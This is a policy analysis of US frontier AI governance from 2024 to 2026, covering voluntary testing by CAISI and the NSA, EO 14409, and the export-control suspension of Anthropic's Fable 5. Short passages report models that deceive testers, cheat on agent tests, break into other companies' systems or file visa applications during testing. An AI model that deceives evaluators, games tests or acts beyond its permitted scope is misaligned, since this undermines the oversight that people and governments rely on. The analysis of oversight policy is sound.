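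MacKenzie is mostly right about the testing, because the institute's published tests in 2024 had already concentrated on biology, hacking and software. But Carvao has a point about the risks Lutnick left out, which include loss of control. "Demonstrable" is also a poor criterion for finding misalignment, because a model that deceives its testers may show nothing wrong until after its release. Karnofsky's plan was mainly about this danger.

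### The Senate rejects a moratorium on state laws

The reversal had so far removed federal rules but left states free to write their own. Republicans in Congress tried to change that by including a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill. States that kept enforcing their AI laws would have risked losing federal money for broadband.

Supporters tried to save the moratorium by weakening it. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that they cut it to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, argued that a late draft still put the entire $42 billion broadband programme at risk.

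On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI regulation from the budget bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. A group of parents whose children had died after online harms also objected. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, one mother said that, without federal action, the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products with "no rules and no accountability". Trump signed the budget act without the moratorium on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy.

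The vote neither created nor ended any duties. It was also weak evidence that 99 senators wanted rules for frontier models, because Cantwell's own examples were robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles, and many Republicans were defending states' rights. But it allowed Newsom to sign SB 53 that September without facing a federal ban.

### The AI Action Plan

Trump's advisers published the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It opens with the statement that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies and put no new legal duty on developers (full text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

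Many of the plan's recommendations were about removing rules. Agencies were to look for regulations that hindered AI, reopen Federal Trade Commission cases that burdened it, and consider a state's AI laws when awarding funding. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compared the funding proposal with the failed moratorium and raised the question of whether it would meet the same resistance. Under the plan, however, the federal government was not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

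It also proposed more government expertise on dangerous AI than any earlier Trump policy had. Several of its recommendations resemble what Karnofsky advised governments to do in 2023.

| Karnofsky's advice, 2023 | AI Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hire people who understand the risks | Recruit leading AI researchers to CAISI, the Energy and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies |
| Build relationships with the leading companies | Test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers |
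| Gather intelligence on AI in other countries | Collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects |
| Pay for alignment research through the National Science Foundation and DARPA | Start a DARPA programme, with CAISI and the foundation, on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them robust |
| Help companies protect their models | Work with developers against hackers and disloyal insiders |
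| Avoid research that makes AI more capable | Invest in new methods that advance AI capabilities |

The last row shows a clear disagreement, and the plan's title, *Winning the Race*, fits Karnofsky's fear that officials would focus on beating other countries. Still, although the administration opposed regulation, it had endorsed much of the preparation he wanted governments to do first.

Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on testing frontier models but said the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The following January, the House Science Committee (2026) was still asking what was hindering implementation. The think tank CNAS (2025) urged the government to fund CAISI properly and to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary measures proved inadequate.

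### What happened to the 2024 testing agreements

The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place after Biden's order was revoked and the institute was renamed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025) reports that the company had worked with the American testers for more than a year on cyber, chemical and biological risks. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later tested the released version by attacking it. It found two new security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

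Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both governments' testers examined safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before release. Anthropic released those models in May and August, so the work continued through the US institute's renaming in June. The testers received versions of the models without protections, internal documents, and live scores from the systems that detect misuse, which was far better access than the Ada Lovelace Institute had described in 2024. After one successful attack, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards.

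Anthropic also had a voluntary partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier built through the partnership, which the company was already using to look for nuclear misuse in conversations with Claude.

CAISI itself disclosed less to the public. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a three-paragraph notice that refers readers to the companies' own posts and, unlike the joint reports of 2024, gives no scores. CAISI disclosed more about foreign systems. At the end of September it published a detailed evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found them less capable and much less secure than leading American ones.

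NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, states that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson likewise said the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). Neither account dates the change, so it is unclear which terms applied to the 2025 tests. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

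### The December order against state laws

On 11 December, Trump returned to the problem that Congress had left unsolved. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Executive Order 14365, argues that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for startups. It also accuses states of forcing ideological bias into models and of regulating beyond their borders. Trump wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard", and until then he gave federal officials several ways to act against the states:

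- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- States on that list would lose some of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed, and agencies would consider similar conditions on other grants.
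- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt, or displace, conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices displaced state laws that required models to alter truthful answers.

The order also required Trump's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws. It listed exceptions for laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI, but not for laws on frontier safety.

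None of this repealed a state law, because a president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order. The task force would have to persuade a court. The deadlines for the task force and the list both fell in 2026, and SB 53 took effect as planned.

The order criticises Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination but does not mention California's SB 53. SB 53 was still an obvious target, because most of its duties require companies to publish or report information. The First Amendment argument is the more serious threat to it, since American courts sometimes protect companies from having to make statements. The interstate commerce argument looks weaker, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian law on pork even though most of the farmers affected were in other states.

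The complaint about a patchwork has some merit because New York and California set different deadlines for incident reports. But the two laws are otherwise similar, and their main duties fall on a few very large companies. The parents' objection from July also applies here, since if the task force succeeded before Congress acted, it would remove state duties without replacing them with federal ones.

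### Had the assumption of 2022 returned?

Federal law in December 2025 was close to what Karnofsky had assumed in 2022. No federal rule required a frontier developer to assess a model's dangers, report on them or delay a release. Magma, Karnofsky's hypothetical AI company, could have made these decisions itself. But Trump did not restore the old assumption, because Biden had never taken such decisions away from companies.

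Trump ended companies' duty to report but kept the testing, while officials talked less about safety and more about national security. Federal knowledge of frontier models still became less secure. Any company that passed the threshold had to report in 2024, but in 2025 the government depended on what OpenAI, Anthropic and any other willing developer chose to show it, and OpenAI or Anthropic could have stopped at any time.

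| Measure | August 2022 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government knowledge of models | None | By compulsion above 10²⁶ operations; otherwise by consent | By consent |
| Testing before release | None | By consent | By consent |
| Legal duties on developers | None | By compulsion, but only a duty to report | None |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | None |
| Direction of research or development | None | None | None |

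The last row stays at "none", although the Action Plan proposes that agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". This condition could influence how companies train their models, but it applies only to government purchases, and its purpose is not safety or security.

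## Executive Order 14409 and government testing before release, 2026

At the end of 2025, federal scientists could test a frontier model only with its developer's permission. That was still true a year later, but the government was asking developers for much more. On 2 June 2026, Donald Trump, who had cancelled Biden's reporting requirement on his first day in office, signed Executive Order 14409. It invites developers to give the government access to the models that are best at hacking before anyone else outside the company gets them.

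### Why the administration changed course

The main reason was the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Around the end of April, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies, security firms and trade groups to discuss the risks from such models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Officials were also considering requiring the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments used, but Trump left this compulsory testing out of the June order.

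On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that its testing centre, CAISI, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so five developers had now promised it access. Axios called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, treats the June order as broadly a continuation of earlier policy, because it also relies on voluntary tests and partnerships with industry. That is right about the law, but officials had become more eager to see the models.

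Hacking was also an easy risk for this administration to take seriously. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already told CAISI in 2025 to focus on national security, and a model that finds flaws in software is as useful to defenders as to attackers. Section 2 of the order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Early access would therefore give defenders a head start on repairing their systems. Karnofsky recommended this kind of defensive work in Phase 2 of his plan, but he expected it to begin after somebody had built a reliably aligned system.

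Trump almost signed an earlier draft on 21 May. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony when he pulled out. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) says he was reportedly worried that the order would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. The draft would have asked developers to share their models up to 90 days before release, but the signed order reduced this to 30.

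The reduction from 90 days to 30 matters less than it seems. The draft was already voluntary, according to the technology site Gizmodo, which obtained a copy, so Trump gave up no power to compel anyone by shortening the period. The two periods also end at different points. Gizmodo describes the 90 days as ending at a model's wider release, while the 30 days end at its release to a first group of "trusted partners". The public might get the model weeks or months after that.

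### What section 3 asks of a developer

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a secret test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for sharing models. It put the Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon) and Homeland Security in charge. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codes, and Homeland Security through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. These departments only had to consult the Commerce Department, and the order does not mention CAISI.

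A developer that takes part goes through five steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA, the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and, where appropriate, others at the Pentagon. The decision depends on whether the model's hacking ability passes a classified threshold.
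3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The purpose of giving them early access is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model to those partners, and to everybody else when it chooses.

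Suppose Magma wants banks and power companies to start using its new model on 1 July. Government testers could have it from 1 June. If they found that it could shut down a regional power grid, they could warn Magma and start fixing the grid's software, but section 3 gives them no way to stop Magma from going ahead on 1 July.

Unlike the compute thresholds in EU and California law, this threshold depends on what the model can do, so it could catch a small model that is very good at hacking. But someone has to test the model first, and because the threshold is secret, a developer may have to ask the NSA whether a model meets it.

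Section 3(c) is meant to reassure the industry. It says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials may do under section 3 and leaves their powers under other laws intact, so it does not rule out blocking a model. By early July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might examine how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply with the order.

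According to the same briefing, voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. The briefing also warns that collecting sensitive details about unreleased models in federal computer systems would give hackers a new target. The order provided no new funding.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

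On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, pointed out that the timing was awkward because Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed only days earlier that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

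Officials went through the framework with companies at the White House the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that those attending agreed to the arrangement. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies allowed to know the details.

Some of the contents leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), officials from several agencies would take part in reviewing models, which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of everyone who used them. These are sensible precautions against theft, and Karnofsky wanted Magma to guard its models just as carefully.

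The order made the benchmark classified but not the framework, so outsiders had expected to see the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government sent it 132 pages that month, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then reached an agreement about the records, but the administration still refused to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

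The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just under the threshold, and the questions might reveal which attacks the NSA knows how to carry out. But these reasons don't apply to the rules on who may become a trusted partner or what the government may do with a company's model, and publishing those rules wouldn't help a hacker.

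Although the framework is voluntary, its secrecy also helps the companies that are already ahead, because only invited companies have read it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that groups from both left and right wanted the White House to publish the text. Open-source developers arguably need a review most, because they cannot take back model weights they have published. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), officials did discuss open-source models at the August meetings, and Nvidia, which supports them, sent staff. Vice President JD Vance had warned of this kind of advantage in Paris the year before, saying that AI rules would unfairly benefit established companies.

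### The NSA sets the threshold and applies it

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Outside experts don't know where the threshold is, so they could not point out a mistake. If the NSA set it too high, for example, a dangerous model could miss the review.

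This is less of a problem for companies worried about unfair treatment than it would be under a licensing system, where the same official could keep a product off the market. Being covered delays a developer by 30 days at most, and the developer can decline to take part. But these limits don't help a hospital whose software the missed model could break into.

Liu suggests that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres do research for the government under long-term contracts and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do.

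Liu concedes that another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The expense is probably manageable, but the delay is a harder problem because Trump dropped the May draft over fears of slowing American companies, and a developer in a close race can skip a voluntary process that takes too long.

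The proposal also solves only part of the problem. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which sponsors the research centres, so the centres would be independent of the AI companies but less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. They might still catch technical errors. Publishing the criteria for partners would be much cheaper and would not delay any model's release.

### CAISI becomes CAISSI

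While the NSA gained a new role, the government's existing testing centre was in trouble. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, according to a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported his departure on 20 July. The head of NIST has been the centre's acting director since then. The centre's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

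In June the centre was told to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Gizmodo, which cited the Wall Street Journal. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. But the centre's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the ban may not have covered foreign models.

By October the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a remit close to the one Lutnick announced in 2025, including the duty to resist foreign regulation of American technology.

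Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run CAISSI about six months earlier.

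In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report to a White House office under an informal arrangement, although the centre still belonged to the Commerce Department. Critics worried that politics would influence the centre's work and that officials might change or suppress findings to please the industry. ABC News reported that others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

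The second argument has some merit, given the budget, and the science adviser and cyber director need to know what the models can do. But CAISSI cannot block a release, so its influence depends on people believing its findings. If the White House supervises the staff and nobody outside sees the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether anybody has softened them. Publishing even a short summary of each test would answer much of the criticism, whoever the staff report to.

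### The dispute over British testing

The Trump administration also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to show new models to the UK AI Security Institute before release. In October it let them share models with the institute again, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report. The request may explain why Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September.

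If it does, Anthropic may have been doing what its own government asked in that episode, rather than using its right to refuse a voluntary test, as it seemed. Either way, the British institute had less access than it appeared to have on paper, because it needed the developer's consent and, for a time, also needed the US government not to object.

The request was a poor tradeoff for safety because it kept new models from the British institute, which had about eight times CAISSI's budget, at a time when CAISSI had no permanent director. The institute had been handling unreleased American models since 2024, which weakens the usual argument for limiting access, that every extra copy or login makes theft easier. The reversal did not settle whether the institute could become a trusted partner under Trump's framework. Axios had reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government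 would qualify.

### What the tests look for

Executive Order 14409 addresses only hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model, however dangerous it was. CAISI's tests also cover biological and chemical risks, so a developer could have a model tested for biological risks under its agreement with CAISI even if the NSA had no interest in it.

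Neither the order nor CAISSI's remit mentions misalignment. CAISSI must look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in systems from rival countries. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift in focus from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, under Biden's order to AI security under Trump's. According to the AI Now Institute page, the leaked parts of the framework do not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

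There are two partial exceptions. CAISSI's research blog has an article on models that cheat in tests of AI agents, which can make other results unreliable and may be an early sign of misalignment. And on 5 June Trump issued a memorandum requiring the AI systems that military and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". But this requirement covers government use, and a company can release a model to the public without meeting it.

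Tests of hacking ability are relevant to misalignment because they show how much damage a model could do if it turned against its users, or whether it could break out of a laboratory, but they don't show whether it would try. To find that out, testers would need to study how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, or search its training and internal workings for signs of unwanted goals, and 30 days may not be enough.

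The review also comes too late for this danger. The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July happened during the companies' own tests. Under the order, government access starts no more than 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners. By then, a developer may have been running the model internally for months, which is the period that matters most for Magma.

### Incident reports and the grades for 2026

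The administration did respond to accidents inside companies, though not through the testing framework. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that during testing, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The department processed none of them. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, said that all AI companies had to report security incidents involving their models and fix the problems. The task force described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

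The task force did not specify a penalty or say how it would enforce the demand. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force formally adopted its charter about a week later. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

This makes government knowledge hard to grade. The task force called reporting mandatory, and a company that sells to the government would be unwise to refuse. But a grade of "by compulsion" requires a law or order, and the task force only issued a statement. Biden's reporting duty was at least based on the Defense Production Act. The grade therefore stays at "by consent", with the pressure noted, and would rise if the administration tied the demand to a statute.

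Government testing is easier to assess. Five developers had announced agreements with CAISI by May, and more had joined discussions of the NSA's framework by August, but any of them could still refuse testing.

| Measure | December 2025 | December 2026 | Basis in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government knowledge of models | By consent | By consent, under pressure | Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409 and CAISSI's agreements; a demand for incident reports with no stated penalty |
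| Testing before release | By consent | By consent | Up to 30 days of access to models that pass the NSA's hacking threshold; CAISSI's tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks |

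## United States intervention in individual models and research, 2026

Executive Order 14409 allowed developers to refuse the government early access to a model. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a legally binding letter, and the company shut down its two newest models that night. In the year's other known cases, officials relied on contracts and requests. They blacklisted Anthropic as a military supplier, opposed its plan to share Mythos more widely, asked OpenAI to let them vet the first customers for GPT-5.6, and asked AI companies to pause research on breaking encryption.

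### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

The first dispute was about a contract. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". The designation required the military to stop using the models and barred defence contractors from using them in government work (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

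Procurement law lets the Pentagon designate and exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage or subvert its products. Officials usually reserve the designation for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls its use against Anthropic legally dubious. It looks like a poor fit, because the company had openly asked for contract terms and the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. Anthropic challenged the designation in federal court.

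Anthropic lost government business because of the designation but could still train models and sell them to everyone else. Agencies began testing Mythos that spring despite the designation, and by early May the White House was drafting guidance to help them get around it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives great power to the agency that negotiates the contract, and that other agencies then look for exceptions.

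In Karnofsky's scenarios, the governments that act mostly restrain careless developers. In this case, the developer asked for limits on how its models could be used, and the government punished it for asking. The designation only set terms for government purchases, so it does not affect the measures on stopping a model or directing research.

### The dispute over access to Mythos

In April, Anthropic first shared Mythos with a small group of companies and institutions that could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. It then proposed adding about 70 organisations. The White House opposed this, reportedly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power. Anthropic told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new users with the government.

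Neither side mentioned a legal order. The objection probably did no more than delay the expansion, because about 200 firms had access by early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). They had joined through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity. But officials were already acting as though they had a say in who got access, weeks before Trump's order invited companies to choose trusted partners together with the government.

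### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked risky requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers from the American and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch.

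Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department threatened criminal charges if the company disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

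The department acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

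Anthropic replied that the problem was minor, and later found in its own tests that weaker models already on sale could produce the same results. If so, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could have used those models instead. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and officials had to decide before the tests were finished. Sacks presented the control as temporary, saying that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable to return "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026).

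### How an "is-informed" letter works

The United States controls exports mostly through public regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists goods, software and technology that need a licence for particular destinations or uses, and a company can check whether its product is listed.

The Commerce Department can use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company privately that a certain kind of export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment, and the company can then apply for a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule. The licence requirement that Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 came in one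 of these letters.

Part of Lutnick's letter relied on a rule about "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer there, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Lutnick applied the idea to Fable and Mythos, so Anthropic needed a licence for a French user in San Francisco as well as for one in Paris.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation, section 744.22, lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

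On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick with 12 questions. They asked what evidence he had, whether other companies' models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

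Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. This only partly answered the representatives, who had asked about the process for emerging technologies rather than the one for licences. Kessler said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre.

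### Was access to Fable an export?

The case for the letter starts with export controls, which have long covered software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes a fast and sweeping suspension as the cautious choice. If foreigners might be able to use a model for cyberattacks, the government should stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This is a reasonable approach to an emergency, because a serious cyberattack may be irreversible, unlike a two-week suspension.

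The government's legal case is strongest for a model's weights. Rozenshtein considers them the clearest example of controlled technology, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. He adds that some of a model's answers might also count if they contain information necessary to build controlled products, such as tools for cyberattacks. The government could also cite distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this.

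But ordinary users never receive the weights; they send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as an export only if the user also received technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the bureau lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

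Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers the distillation argument by comparing Fable to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, although this is slow and difficult. The regulations still exclude that version from the rule on deemed exports. It would be strange to treat a conversation with Fable as an export because it might allow a similar reconstruction.

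The letter's geographical reach is even harder to defend. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but Lutnick's letter also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that Fable's reported hacking ability gave the department some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis. A letter limited to users in China and Russia would have been easier to defend. Anthropic could probably have complied with it without closing the models to everybody, since a website can block users by country much more easily than by nationality.

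The administration had also dropped a better tool, Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a published category for model weights. R Street Institute objects to the whole approach, arguing that export controls work only when there are physical goods to track. This argument goes too far, since Anthropic complied within hours and controlled the only relevant computers. It is much stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

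Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that Fable's answers were informational materials, which American law partly protects from trade restrictions. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the letter was lawful.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick and other senior officials to negotiate, while Amodei stayed in the background. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Bove, the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on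 both models.

| Who wanted access | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens and permanent residents | No licence needed, but Anthropic had shut both models | No licence needed; Mythos 5 returned to approved organisations | No licence needed |
| Foreign employees of approved organisations | Licence for both models | Licence for Fable 5 only | No licence needed |
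| Anthropic's own foreign employees | Licence for both models | Licence for Fable 5 only | No licence needed |
| Other foreign nationals | Licence for both models | Licence for both models | No licence needed |

Anthropic restored Fable to the public on 1 July, after 19 days. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made four promises to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
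- It would tell officials quickly about serious misuse and ways around its safeguards, and share its fixes so that the government could test them.
- It would create teams to work on shared government priorities in AI security, and provide computing power for government testing and research.
- It would help to develop a voluntary security and testing standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help with standards for future models, and report malicious activity.

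Much of this continued existing work, since American officials had already been testing Anthropic's models for nearly two years. The joint research teams and the computing power went beyond that. None of the promises carried a published penalty, but the company now had good reason to expect another letter if it broke them.

### OpenAI lets the government vet its customers

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure every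 relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout and opened a limited preview on 26 June. It sent officials the names of proposed customers, and the officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The company expected to expand the list the following week and release the model generally within weeks.

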